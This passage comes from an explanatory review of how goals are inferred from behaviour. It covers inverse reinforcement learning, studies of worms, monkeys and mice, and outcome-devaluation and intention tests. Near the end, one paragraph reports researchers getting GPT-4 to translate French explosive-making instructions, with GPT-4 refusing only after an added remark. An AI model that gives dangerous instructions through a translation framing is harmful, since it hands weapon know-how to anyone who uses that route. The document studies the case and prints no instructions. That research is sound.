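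The result requires a single best-fitting reward and that c is greater than zero. Roughly, the second condition means that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues found a nine-square grid where this natural-sounding condition fails, because moving up is best when a certain reward is below 4 or above 6 but not in between.

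They also calculate an upper limit on the divergence itself when the discount factor is wrong. This limit can be very loose for patient agents. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99, it is 400, whereas an observer who guesses at random when the agent always takes the same action has a divergence of only 1.4.

Hong and colleagues also tested the idea on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Ten people played it, and tended to crash because they didn't allow enough for gravity. The observer had to infer the pad's position from the behaviour of a policy trained to imitate these players. The error in its estimate fell steadily as the researchers moved its model from perfect play towards this policy. This was a favourable test, since the observer had only one number to infer and its model moved straight towards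 the correct model.

Skalse and Abate object that two sets of reward weights can be close together even when they rank policies in opposite orders. They add that real behaviour seldom has a single best-fitting reward. Both sides can be right about the squirrel. Assuming 0.985 instead of 0.99 brings the observer closer to the true value of the nut, and close enough to give the right advice. But the accuracy the observer needs depends on the size of the rewards, which the observer is trying to find out, and on the delays before them.

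An observer who asks people what they prefer also needs a model of how they choose. Researchers often show people two short clips of behaviour and assume that they favour the one with more total reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give an example in which one car is speeding towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet, and another narrowly avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the second car has lost any reward, but most people would probably prefer its driving. An observer who thought they were adding up rewards might conclude that they don't mind crashes. Knox and colleagues instead assume that people judge how far each clip departs from the best possible decisions. This assumption predicted people's real choices better than total reward did, and the rewards inferred with it led to better behaviour.

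### Learning the bias from data

An observer could try to learn the agent's bias instead of assuming one. In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this with a neural network, using demonstrations from many similar tasks. Hong and colleagues report that Shah's team concluded it was difficult without prior knowledge. Chan and colleagues add that the benefit over assuming Boltzmann rationality was very limited, which Shah's team attributed to the network being less reliable than exact planning.

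An observer who is free to choose both the reward and the bias can fit any behaviour, so even a better network would still need extra assumptions. More tasks help only if something, such as the bias, stays the same across them. Even then, the observer needs to know what the person wants in some of the tasks, or that the person is usually close to rational. For example, tennis players' aims on court are unusually well known, but their mistakes there may not be a good guide to their mistakes in choosing a career.

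### Agents that are still learning

Some mistakes disappear with practice. Someone new to films might try several genres before learning that they like thrillers, and a recommendation system that treated the early choices as their preferences would misjudge what they like.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers two kinds of learner. The observer knows only that a *no-regret* learner's average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero. A *Boltzmann* learner chooses actions by applying the softmax rule to reward estimates that become accurate over time. The observer sees the learner's actions but not its rewards.

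| Kind of learner | Finding the best action | Matching the learner's eventual choice probabilities | Finding the full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Possible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Boltzmann | Open | Open | Possible |

The results are the same whether the learner faces one choice repeatedly or moves between states. The observer can find a no-regret learner's best action by guessing that it is whatever the learner did last time. For a single repeated choice with rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's total shortfall is at most 1 more than the limit on the learner's own shortfall.

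The proof that the observer cannot recover the full reward uses a learner that always takes the first action. This learner has no regret if the first action is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, or if all the actions are equally good. It behaves the same way in both cases, so the observer cannot tell them apart, however long it watches.

If the agent is a Boltzmann learner, the observer can use the logarithms of its choice frequencies, as with the squirrel's visits to the two trees. The agent's early, ill-informed choices matter less as the record grows.

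Finding the full reward is possible, but finding the best action is still an open problem. This looks odd, but it seems to be because the proved guarantee applies only after the learner has tried every action, and is weak for actions it rarely takes. The bounds the paper conjectures for the open cases have no such conditions.

### When the agent knows more than the observer

An agent can also look irrational because the observer is missing information. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example from medicine. Doctors give treatment A to the 25% of patients who have low blood pressure, and treatment B to everyone else. The records leave out blood pressure, so an observer using standard IRL would conclude that B is better and that doctors make the wrong choice a quarter of the time. A system that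 acted on this conclusion would give B to patients who need A.

Benac and colleagues start from the opposite assumption, that the doctors are nearly always right, and ask how much information must be missing from the records for this to be true. Their method first finds the reward that best explains the recorded data. It then holds this reward fixed and adds a separate adjustment for each patient, keeping the adjustments as small as it can while making the doctors' decisions look nearly optimal. Large adjustments suggest that the records lack something important. In tests on simulated navigation and cancer treatment and on intensive-care data, the adjustments grew with the amount of missing information but changed little when unimportant details were missing.

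The method can't identify what is missing or show that the doctors were right. If they gave A to a quarter of their patients by mistake, the method would still produce adjustments that made those choices look right.

### Several imperfect demonstrators

An observer with many demonstrators, none very good, may not need a detailed model of their mistakes. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) require only a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible reward. They keep only the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within that limit.

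Suppose the rewards for visiting three trees add up to 1. One squirrel divides its time equally between the hazel and the oak, and another between the hazel and the beech. The observer knows that each squirrel's reward is within 0.5 of the best possible. If one tree is worth the whole 1, it must be the hazel. If it were the oak, the second squirrel would fall short by 1, and if it were the beech, the first squirrel would. The observer can conclude this even though neither squirrel spends more than half its time at the hazel, because each squirrel rules out one of the other trees.

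Kim and colleagues prove that if the demonstrators vary enough, this can narrow the possibilities to rewards under which the best policy is optimal or nearly so, even if no demonstrator comes close to that policy. They also construct cases in which maximum entropy IRL, with a different β for each demonstrator, remains wrong by a fixed amount while the upper bound on their own method's error becomes as small as desired.

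Some ambiguity always remains, because a reward that is equal for all three trees passes every test, and Kim and colleagues need additional rules to exclude it. The observer also needs a source for the limits. A limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward, and adding more demonstrators will never restore it.

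## What goals have been inferred from the behaviour of animals?

Researchers can look up the reward function of a simulated agent, but not that of a worm or a mouse. With animals, they therefore usually fit a model to some of the behaviour and test how well it predicts the rest, called the *held-out data*. Accurate predictions don't show that the inferred reward is what the animal wants, because many rewards predict the same behaviour.

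### Worms in search of a temperature

*C. elegans* is a roundworm about a millimetre long. A worm that grows up at 20°C with plenty of food later crawls towards places at that temperature, while one that has starved at 20°C later avoids them. In *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018) investigated how the worms do this.

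The researchers put 80 to 150 worms at a time on a plate without food and filmed them for an hour. Each plate was about six degrees warmer at one end than at the other. The middle was at 17, 20 or 23°C, so that worms seeking 20°C would have to move towards the warmer end, stay put or move towards the cooler end, respectively.

The reward could depend on the temperature and on how fast it was changing for the worm. Yamaguchi and colleagues left out the worm's position because a worm has no way of knowing where it is on the plate. They also assumed that a worm tends to keep crawling as it was, and that changing course takes effort. In their model, the probability that a worm in state s moves to state s′ is

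$$\pi(s'\mid s)\;\propto\;P(s'\mid s)\,e^{v(s')}$$

where P is the probability of reaching s′ without any steering, and v is the long-run value of s′ after subtracting the effort. For example, suppose a worm that didn't steer would be equally likely to get slightly warmer or slightly cooler. If getting warmer is worth 1 more, the worm gets warmer 73% of the time.

Fed worms valued a steady 20°C most. They favoured getting warmer in colder places and cooler in hotter ones. They also tended to crawl along lines of constant temperature, even far from 20°C. Starved worms also tended to follow these lines, but they valued 20°C less than the temperatures around it. They seemed to move away from 20°C using only the current temperature, not how it was changing.

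Yamaguchi and colleagues checked the fed worms' strategy in four ways:

- They fitted a simpler model in which only the temperature mattered. It predicted held-out movements significantly worse (p = 0.0002).
- They simulated worms that followed the inferred strategy. Most of these gathered around 20°C, wherever they started.
- They scrambled the temperature records 1,000 times, in a way that kept them about as smooth as before, and repeated the analysis. Patterns as strong as the real ones almost never appeared by chance (p < 0.001).
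- They repeated the experiment with a strain that lacked a pair of neurons unimportant for this behaviour, and found the same patterns.

Removing the worms' AFD neurons, which respond to changes in temperature, gave a result that is probably more convincing than any of these. The worms lost their preference for warming in cold places and cooling in hot ones, and drifted towards the cold. The inferred strategy no longer included the part that depends on information from these neurons.

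The checks show that the worms weren't crawling at random, but this doesn't establish that they had a goal, since a thermostat's behaviour isn't random either. Yamaguchi and colleagues compare the fed worms' strategy to proportional-derivative control, an engineering technique in which a controller responds to the size of an error and to how fast it is changing. An observer could describe such a worm equally well as a device. The worms may also want food rather than warmth, and use 20°C as a sign of where food is likely to be. The method couldn't detect this, because the reward could depend only on temperature. It also couldn't explain when the worms made sharp turns, because these took up too little of the recordings.

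### Monkeys with mistaken beliefs

Suppose a monkey uses a joystick to steer through a virtual landscape to a target that flashes briefly and disappears. The monkey gets juice if it stops within 0.8 metres of the target. When the target is 4 metres away, the monkey stops after 3.2 metres. It may be saving effort by stopping at the near edge of the rewarded zone, or it may think it has reached the target because it believes the joystick moves it 25% faster than it really does.

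A target at 2 metres would distinguish between these explanations. A monkey saving effort would stop at 1.2 metres, and one with the mistaken belief would stop at 1.6 metres. Standard IRL rules out the second explanation because it assumes that the monkey knows how the joystick works.

Inverse rational control is a method for inferring both what an animal tries to avoid and its mistaken beliefs. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) introduced a version for tasks with discrete states and actions. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) extended it to continuous movement in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*. They call an animal rational if it does the best it can given its beliefs about the task, even if those beliefs are wrong.

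The researcher first lists everything that the animal might be wrong about or care about, such as the speed of the joystick, the reliability of its own eyes and the cost of effort. A particular set of values for these is called θ. The researcher then trains a neural network on many simulated versions of the task, giving it θ as an input, so that one network learns how to act for every θ on the list. The last step is to search for the θ that makes the real animal's actions most probable:

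$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_\theta\;\log\int p(s,a,o\mid\phi,\theta)\,do$$

Here s and a are the recorded states and actions, and φ describes how the task really works. The animal's sensations, o, are noisy and private, so the calculation averages over everything the animal might have sensed.

Kwon and colleagues recovered the true parameters, θ, of simulated agents in a target task called "catching fireflies". This works only because θ contains few parameters. A researcher who allowed the agent to hold any possible belief could not determine its costs.

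In *Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies*, Chen (2022) applied the method to real animals for the first time. The fitted model suggested that a monkey changed how much it relied on what it saw when the controls behaved unexpectedly, and that it valued targets straight ahead more than targets to the side. Chen reports that the model captured the monkey's behaviour, but gives neither a score nor a comparison with other models. The inferred preference for targets straight ahead also depends on an accurate model of the monkey's uncertainty. A monkey that found it harder to judge its position after a turn might neglect targets to the side without valuing them any less.

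Alefantis, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distinct policy identification via model-based belief update*, studied a monkey that moved among three food boxes and used unreliable colour cues to decide when to open them. They assumed that the monkey had already learned how the boxes worked, and calculated what it should have believed at each moment. These beliefs behaved roughly like a timer for each box, whose speed depended on how good the box was. They divided the monkey's behaviour into three policies that it seemed to switch between. They chose the number three in advance and left comparisons with other numbers for later.

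Researchers can tell people, but not monkeys, which goal to pursue, so they can use people to check whether a method infers goals correctly. In *Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys*, both species did the same balancing task, which could be done with either of two objectives. The researchers simulated both objectives, found features of the movements that distinguished them, and confirmed that these features revealed which objective a person had been told to pursue. They then used the features to interpret the monkeys' movements. This assumes that the features indicate the same objectives in monkeys as in people, but the two species did behave similarly under matched conditions.

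### Thirsty mice in a maze

Several groups have tested their methods on the same recordings of mice. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg and colleagues (2021) let mice wander for a night in a dark maze that branched like a tree, with 63 junctions and 64 dead ends. Ten of the mice were thirsty and could get water at one of the dead ends at most once every 90 seconds. Another ten had no shortage of water.

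The thirsty mice learned the six-turn route to water after only about ten successes. But they spent 90% of their time in the maze exploring, and kept exploring long after they knew the way.

Suppose a mouse passes a junction halfway along the route 100 times, 50 times before drinking and 50 times after. It takes the passage towards the water 90% of the time before drinking and 10% of the time afterwards. If the state is just the mouse's location and the reward never changes, the model has to give the same probabilities on every visit, so the highest average probability it can give the mouse's choices is 50%. If the state also included whether the mouse had just drunk, the average could be 72% (again taking a geometric average).

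A single fixed reward would work if the state included how thirsty the mouse was. But an observer can't see thirst, so models usually let the reward change. Earlier applications of IRL assumed one reward function for all of an animal's behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that mapped what rats valued in a square arena before and after training, and another that compared the migration routes preferred by male and female shearwaters.

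Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, let the reward drift. Their method, DIRL, finds a few maps of the maze, each giving a value to every location, and mixes them in proportions that change smoothly over time:

$$r_t(s)=\sum_k w_k(t)\,u_k(s)$$

where u_k is a map and w_k(t) is its weight at time t. The weight of a map with a peak at the water could fall gradually as the mouse drank.

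Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, let the reward function change abruptly instead. In their model, the mouse has a small number of reward functions and follows one at a time. They call these intentions, though they needn't involve any plan. The method starts with a guess at the reward functions and at how often the mouse switches. For every step, it calculates how likely each intention is, using what the mouse did both before and after. It then works out a new reward function for each intention from the steps that probably belong to it, and repeats the process until the estimates settle. Working out the rewards is fast because, as in Hotz and Miller's method, differences in Q come directly from choice frequencies.

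Zhu and colleagues used 200 paths by the thirsty mice and 207 by the others, and held out a fifth of each set. For both groups, their method predicted the held-out paths better than DIRL did. Adding a second intention also improved their method much more than it improved DIRL. They chose two intentions for each group using the Bayesian information criterion, which balances goodness of fit against the number of parameters.

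In the thirsty mice, one intention led straight to the water and was more likely early in a trip, while the other led back to the entrance and was more likely later. In the mice that weren't thirsty, the water-seeking intention was replaced by one that kept the mouse wandering around the maze.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that animals probably switch between goals in discrete steps. Their comparison only partly supports this, because their method also did better than the competing method in a simulation where each method had a single fixed reward. Some of its advantage may therefore come from a better way of calculating rewards. Ke and colleagues add that DIRL needs very similar paths, which makes it poorly suited to mice that wander.

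It is also odd that neither of the intentions inferred for the thirsty mice was exploration, since Rosenberg and colleagues found that the mice spent most of their time exploring. Part of the difference may come from how Zhu and colleagues prepared the paths. But a model with two goals can outperform other models and still leave out much of what the animals were doing.

### Letting the past matter

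A mouse that explores efficiently avoids places it has just been. A reward that depends only on the mouse's current location cannot express this, because a new passage becomes less attractive once the mouse has visited it. Ke and colleagues therefore let the reward depend on the last few locations. They also let the chance of switching goals depend on where the mouse is, since a mouse that has just reached the water is likely to want something else next. On simulated data and two sets of animal recordings, models that included recent locations in the reward did better than models that did not.

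Memory makes the model much larger. The maze has 127 locations. If the mouse can stay put or move to a neighbouring location, there are 379 possible combinations of its present and previous locations, and 1,257 of its present and two previous locations. Each combination may need its own reward under each goal.

The *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) learns from the data how far back to look. On the ten thirsty mice, its log-likelihood on held-out data was −0.65, against −0.73 for the method of Ke and colleagues. If these are averages per move in natural logarithms, the newer model gave the mice's real moves an average probability of 52%, and the older one 48%. The goals it inferred were to find water, go home and explore. The researchers chose to have three goals partly because the score levelled off beyond that, and partly because they already expected water-seeking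 and homing.

Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, looked for smaller components that several goals might share. Their *motifs* are patterns of movement, such as heading for one part of the maze, and each goal's reward is a weighted sum of them. They sorted the mice's paths into water-seeking, home-seeking and exploration with an existing method, then inferred a reward for each with their own. Because these rewards produced behaviour close to the mice's, they treated the rewards as ground truth and checked whether the motifs could reproduce them.

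The motifs reproduced the main features, with peaks at the water and at home. But this is a weak check, because the rewards that stood in for the truth came from the same method and the same mice. Wang and colleagues also compared both sets of rewards with an idealised set, in which water-seeking is rewarded only at the water, home-seeking only at home, and exploration slightly everywhere. Both sets had a correlation of only about 0.4 with the idealised one. Most motifs belonged mainly to one goal, so in this maze there was little sign of the sharing between goals that the method was designed to find.

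Wang and colleagues conclude that natural behaviour is better described as a smooth blend than as a series of abrupt switches. This seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues, but Wang and colleagues' main evidence comes from body movements filmed at 30 frames a second, such as a mouse turning and grooming at the same time. A mouse could blend its movements smoothly and still change its mind abruptly about where to go.

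Zhu and colleagues also studied nine mice choosing between two spouts, only one of which gave water. Once a mouse was choosing correctly about three quarters of the time, the water moved to the other spout. The state was the mouse's recent choices and whether each had produced water. Including the last three trials in the state gave the best predictions on held-out data, and including more made them worse. Three trials already give 64 possible states, and each extra trial multiplies the number by four.

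The information criterion allowed either two or three intentions, and Zhu and colleagues chose three because they were easier to interpret biologically.

| Name given to the intention | After getting water | After getting none |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Stays with the same spout | Switches |
| Disengaged | Stays with the same spout | Chooses about equally |
| Exploration | Switches | Switches |

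The mice were right on 86% of trials under the exploitation intention, and on 64% and 56% under the others. Exploration was most common just after the water had moved and usually lasted only a few trials. The intentions are a useful summary of how the mice behaved, but each row describes a policy, and it isn't clear that each policy has its own goal. A mouse that switches every time might be looking for information or might have a habit of alternating. A reward for switching is consistent with both explanations, as a reward for turning left was for the rat in the T-maze.

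### Hunting and learning

In *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026) present a single framework for inferring both rewards that switch suddenly and rewards that drift with experience. They applied it to two very different activities.

In one experiment, mice hunted crickets, and the method found a small set of objectives that a mouse switched between during a single hunt. A cricket moves, so a mouse can't learn a fixed route to it, as it can to the water in the labyrinth.

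In the other, mice learned to find their way through a labyrinth with cues, and the method tracked gradual changes in their rewards as they learned. In both cases, the fitted models predicted held-out actions and generated long stretches of new behaviour that reproduced important features of the mice's performance.

Generating behaviour is a harder test of a model than predicting the next action. A model that always predicts that a mouse will keep running in the same direction would be right most of the time, but a simulated mouse that followed it would never catch a cricket. Small errors also build up over a long simulation, so the model has to capture how actions fit together. But a model could still pass by copying the mice's policy, without having the right reward.

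The drifting rewards are also hard to interpret because a mouse might want water equally throughout its training while gradually learning what the cues mean. In a model where the mouse understands the labyrinth from the start, early wrong turns will count as evidence that it wanted something else, and the inferred reward will drift as the mouse learns. Inverse rational control could in principle represent this learning as a changing belief, but distinguishing changing beliefs from changing rewards would take independent evidence of what the mouse knew at each stage.

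### Animals that watch each other

When animals forage together, each animal's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. Suppose two feeding sites are equally good, but a follower values being with the leader at 2 and thinks there is an 80% chance that the leader will go left. Going left is then worth 1.6 to the follower and going right is worth 0.4, so with β = 1 it goes left 77% of the time. An animal that didn't care about company, but thought the food on the left was better by 1.2, would also go left 77% of the time. If the leader instead had an 80% chance of going right, the follower would go left only 23% of the time, while the other animal's choices wouldn't change.

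Ke and colleagues mention a 2018 study that used IRL to infer rewards that explain how pigeons flock, and worked out which birds led and which followed. *MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) infers a separate reward for each animal from recordings of several moving at once. Each reward depends on the state of the whole group, so it can include both places and the positions of other animals. The method gives each possible action a long-run value, averaged over what the other animals are likely to do, and adjusts the rewards until the actions the animals took score higher than randomly drawn alternatives. It also requires the values at successive moments to be consistent. It needs no further experiments and no simulator, which helps because nobody has a faithful simulator of a group of animals.

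From recordings of animals foraging together, the method inferred different rewards for leaders and followers, both in the places they valued and in how they valued each other's positions. Zhang and colleagues say they are looking for rewards compatible with the behaviour, and don't claim to have found the only ones.

They also assume that each animal's expectations match what the others tend to do. If a follower wrongly expected the leader to go left, the method would have to attribute the follower's choice to a preference for something on the left.

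### What the models leave to the researcher

All these studies rely on a researcher to decide what the animal might care about. The worms' reward could depend only on temperature, and the labyrinth rewards mostly on location, so neither could represent a dislike of a smell.

Researchers also name the goals after inferring them. Zhu and colleagues call the intention that leads mice back to the entrance "tired", while Wang and colleagues call similar behaviour home-seeking and say the mice return for shelter. The model shows where the mice went, but not whether they went to rest, to be safe, or for some other reason.

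Adding memory and switches between goals makes these problems worse, because the model can then fit almost any behaviour. For example, a model of a mouse in a maze could have four "intentions": to turn left, turn right, go back or stay put. If the mouse can switch intentions at every step, the model is just a table of how often one move follows another. If switching also depends on location, there is a separate table for every location. Such a model describes a device in Orseau and colleagues' sense, although it consists entirely of reward functions.

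Testing on held-out data helps to reveal when a model has memorised chance patterns in the data it was fitted to, as happened with the mice at the spouts when the model's memory covered more than three trials. But a table of moves can also predict new paths well, so good predictions don't show that the animal has goals. To support that claim, a model with goals should predict new paths better than the best model without them. In the labyrinth, Zhu and colleagues compared their method only with DIRL and with random moves.

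Rosenberg and colleagues offer a more demanding benchmark. Their best models, which predict a mouse's choice partly from its recent moves, leave an uncertainty of about 1.24 bits per decision, compared with 1.58 bits for guessing among three directions. This means the models give the real choice an average probability of about 42%, compared with 33% for guessing. These results can't be compared directly with the scores from IRL, which look better, because the studies may divide the mice's movements into choices differently.

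The difference between the thirsty mice and the others is better evidence of a goal, because the researchers knew independently of the model which mice were thirsty, and the water-seeking reward appeared only in those mice, as expected. Nobody varied how tired the mice were, so there is no similar evidence for "tired".

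## What experiments show that an inferred goal is the animal's own?

A thirsty mouse that runs to the water in a familiar maze may be pursuing the water or repeating a series of turns that has become automatic. A reward function that peaks at the water fits its behaviour in either case. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to change something that would affect what the mouse does if it is pursuing water, but not if it is repeating its turns.

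People act in both ways too. A *habit*, in this sense, is a response that a situation triggers directly, whatever its result. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, gives the example of switching on a light, which someone may do to read or just because they have walked into a dark room. Someone who does it out of habit may keep doing it after the switch has broken. Nelson also describes someone who set out to fetch the car and stopped on the way to put on gardening boots.

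### Spoiling the reward

The standard test is outcome devaluation. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, carried it out as follows:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also received a second kind that didn't depend on pressing.
2. The researchers gave some rats an aversion to the food they had earned, and the others an aversion to the free food. The usual way to do this is to inject lithium chloride, which causes nausea, after the rat has eaten.
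3. The rats could then press the lever again, but no food came.
4. In a final test, the researchers checked that the two aversions were about equally strong.

In the test without food, rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed the lever less than the other rats. Illness or a general dislike of the place should have affected both groups. The difference suggests that the rats combined two things they had learned at separate times: that pressing produced this food, and that this food was now disgusting. If a rat presses only because it likes pressing, or because seeing the lever triggers the response, an aversion to the food should make no difference.

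Experimenters need to withhold the food during the test, because otherwise a rat pressing out of habit could get a disgusting pellet and learn to stop. In *Stimulus control of habits* (2023), devaluation had no effect on rats' pressing while no food came, but reduced it once pressing produced food again.

### Does practice turn goals into habits?

Adams reported in 1982 that the effect of devaluing the food depends on training. Rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed the lever less after devaluation, whereas rats that had earned 500 pressed as much as rats whose food had not been devalued. Both groups had acquired the aversion, since both pressed less when the food returned. The heavily trained rats seemed to be pressing out of habit.

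Nelson describes several attempts to find out why. Repetition alone doesn't seem to be the reason, because rats that pressed as often as the 500-reward group but earned only 100 rewards could still be sensitive to devaluation if they were trained over two days rather than ten. Rats that received most of their food without pressing for it, and pressed relatively little, became insensitive. The reward schedule also matters. If food comes after a certain number of presses, a rat that presses faster gets more of it. If food becomes available only after a certain time, pressing faster makes little difference, and habits appear sooner.

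A habit doesn't necessarily replace the goal permanently. In Nelson's experiments, heavily trained rats became sensitive to the food's value again when the rule for earning food or the size of the reward changed.

Researchers disagree about how reliably extensive training makes actions habitual. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* (2024) describes the effect as repeatedly replicated in animals and humans, while *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (2019) cites many studies in which it did not occur. In experiments by Colwill and Rescorla in the 1980s, rats that had learned several actions for several rewards stayed sensitive to devaluation. The rate of reward may explain some of the disagreement. *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (2025) found that extensively trained rats stayed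 sensitive to devaluation when food became available about every 90 seconds, but not when it became available about every 15 seconds. González and de Brugada (2026) found in *Habits in Pavlovian learning* that training can also affect responses to signals of food.

The evidence in people is weaker. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues had people press keys to earn two kinds of snack, then eat one kind until they were sick of it. People with one day of training then pressed less for that snack, while people with three days did not. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) reported five failures to produce habits by extra training, including attempts to replicate this result. Two later teams also failed to replicate it. They found that most people in both training groups had hardly changed their behaviour, and suggested that one day was already enough to form a habit.

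In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suggest that many of these people kept responding because they still wanted the snack. They knew they wouldn't have to eat it straight away and might have been saving it for later. The researchers repeated the experiment with 107 students, using money instead of snacks, and devalued one outcome by making it cost the students money. Extra training again made no difference to how much they cut back. Of the students with three days of training, 77% were in the group that adjusted strongly, compared with 56% of those with one day. Students who adjusted less also tended to rate the devalued outcome as less unpleasant, though the correlation was only 0.32. Some may therefore have been acting out of habit, but the result shows that persistence alone is poor evidence of a habit.

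We can misjudge rats in a similar way. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar water. They made some of the rats ill straight after a session with the sugar water and tested them the next day without it. These rats did less of the second action than rats made ill six hours after the session, but just as much of the first. In another experiment, rats that had tasted the sugar water again before the test also did less of the first action. They may have needed to taste it to discover that they no longer liked it. Rescorla found that rats sometimes performed actions less without tasting the food again, possibly because the actions in those experiments were closer to the moment of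 eating. An animal that fails a devaluation test may therefore have a goal but be wrong about how much it will enjoy reaching it.

### Making the action unnecessary

Instead of spoiling the food, an experimenter can break the link between the action and the food. This is called contingency degradation. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, measure the link by

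$$\Delta P=P(\text{outcome}\mid\text{action})-P(\text{outcome}\mid\text{no action})$$

Suppose a rat gets food 60% of the time when it presses a lever and never when it doesn't. The difference between these probabilities, ΔP, is 0.6. If the experimenter also gives food 60% of the time when the rat doesn't press, ΔP falls to zero and pressing is wasted effort. In an *omission* test, pressing prevents or delays the food, so ΔP is negative.

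Nelson describes a 1998 omission test in which pressing one of two levers delayed the delivery of sugar water. Rats that had earned 120 rewards on each lever learned to press the delaying lever less, while rats that had earned 360 kept pressing both about equally.

Molinero and colleagues looked for the same effect in people, who pressed keys to win points. The researchers trained one response in 24 two-minute blocks and another in 6, both with a ΔP of 0.6, then changed ΔP to −0.3. In the first experiment, with 50 students, presses per second fell from 0.90 to 0.38 for the response with more training and from 0.88 to 0.36 for the other. The researchers also found no effect of extra training in two further experiments.

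An animal given free food might work less just because it is full or busy eating. *Controlling one's world* describes a control for this in marmosets that worked for two kinds of juice. The monkeys sometimes received free juice of the kind they were working for and sometimes of the other kind. They worked less when the free juice was the same kind, which fullness alone would not explain.

### What it means to act for a reason

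Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define this idea formally. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make some other action just as good as the one it chose. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, so she wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, which also destroys Alice's car. He would still light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed, but not if the money were certain to arrive, so he intends to get the money but doesn't intend to destroy the car.

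For a single outcome O, the condition is that some alternative policy π̂ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[U_{O\leftarrow\pi}]$$

where π is what the agent does, U is its utility, and O←π means that the outcome is fixed as it would have been under π. Suppose pressing costs a rat 1 and the food is worth 5. Pressing gives the rat 4 and doing nothing gives it 0. With the food guaranteed, doing nothing gives it 5, so it presses for the food. The lever also clicks. With only the click guaranteed, doing nothing still gives 0, so the click is a side effect.

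Sometimes no single outcome is a sufficient reason to act. Someone might give to charity to help people, impress friends and pay less tax, but keep the money if any one of these were the only benefit. Under the full definition, an agent therefore intends a set of outcomes that together are a sufficient reason, none of which could be left out. The agent also intends the steps towards its goal. A robot that has to grind beans to make coffee intends to grind them, because it would skip that step if the beans were already ground.

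An observer usually doesn't know the agent's utility, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which the observer fixes the outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent responds optimally to every change and switches policy only when it strictly gains. The first condition is as demanding here as in the causal tests for agency.

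The test can be applied to a program that learned to play the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it still went to the end of the level. The coin's presence in a place was therefore not a sufficient reason for the program to go there. Programs trained with coins in varied places did change course.

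The definition is closer to contingency degradation than to devaluation, because fixing the outcome makes ΔP zero but leaves the food as attractive as before. Devaluation makes the food unattractive without changing ΔP. Contingency degradation therefore tests whether the animal acts on a belief about what its action achieves, while devaluation tests whether it acts on a desire for the result. *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory* describes rats that, after receiving a drug, still responded to a change in the food's value but seemed not to respond to a change in the contingency. They may have been drawn towards signs of food without understanding what pressing did. An observer who relied on devaluation alone would have credited these rats with more understanding than they showed.

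It can also be hard to guarantee an outcome without changing anything else. Ward and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text to teach the user. More likely, the extra sentence drew attention to the explosive.

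### A behaviour's function and the animal's goal

An animal that passes these tests may still be pursuing a goal that differs from the function of its behaviour. The function of sitting on eggs, for example, is to hatch the bird's own young. But when the ethologist Niko Tinbergen offered oystercatchers a choice between their own egg and a giant artificial one, they tried to sit on the artificial one. An artificial object that draws a stronger response than the natural one is called a *supernormal stimulus*.

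In an ordinary nest, a bird that wants to hatch its own young and one that wants to sit on the biggest egg would behave the same way, just as wanting food and liking left turns predicted the same behaviour for the rat in the T-maze. With a giant egg present, the two goals predict different behaviour. The test doesn't quite settle what the bird wants, because a bird that wanted to hatch its own young might mistake the giant egg for an especially good one of its own.

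A bird's movement can serve a function without showing that the bird has a goal. A greylag goose uses its bill to roll a stray egg back to the nest. Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen found that if someone takes the egg away halfway, the goose often completes the movement with nothing under its bill. The movement's function is to retrieve the egg, but once it has started, it doesn't seem to depend on the egg being there.

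People's goals can also differ from the evolved function of their behaviour. Someone who drinks sugar-free lemonade is pursuing sweetness, although people probably evolved to like sweetness because it signalled energy-rich food.

### The wasp at the burrow

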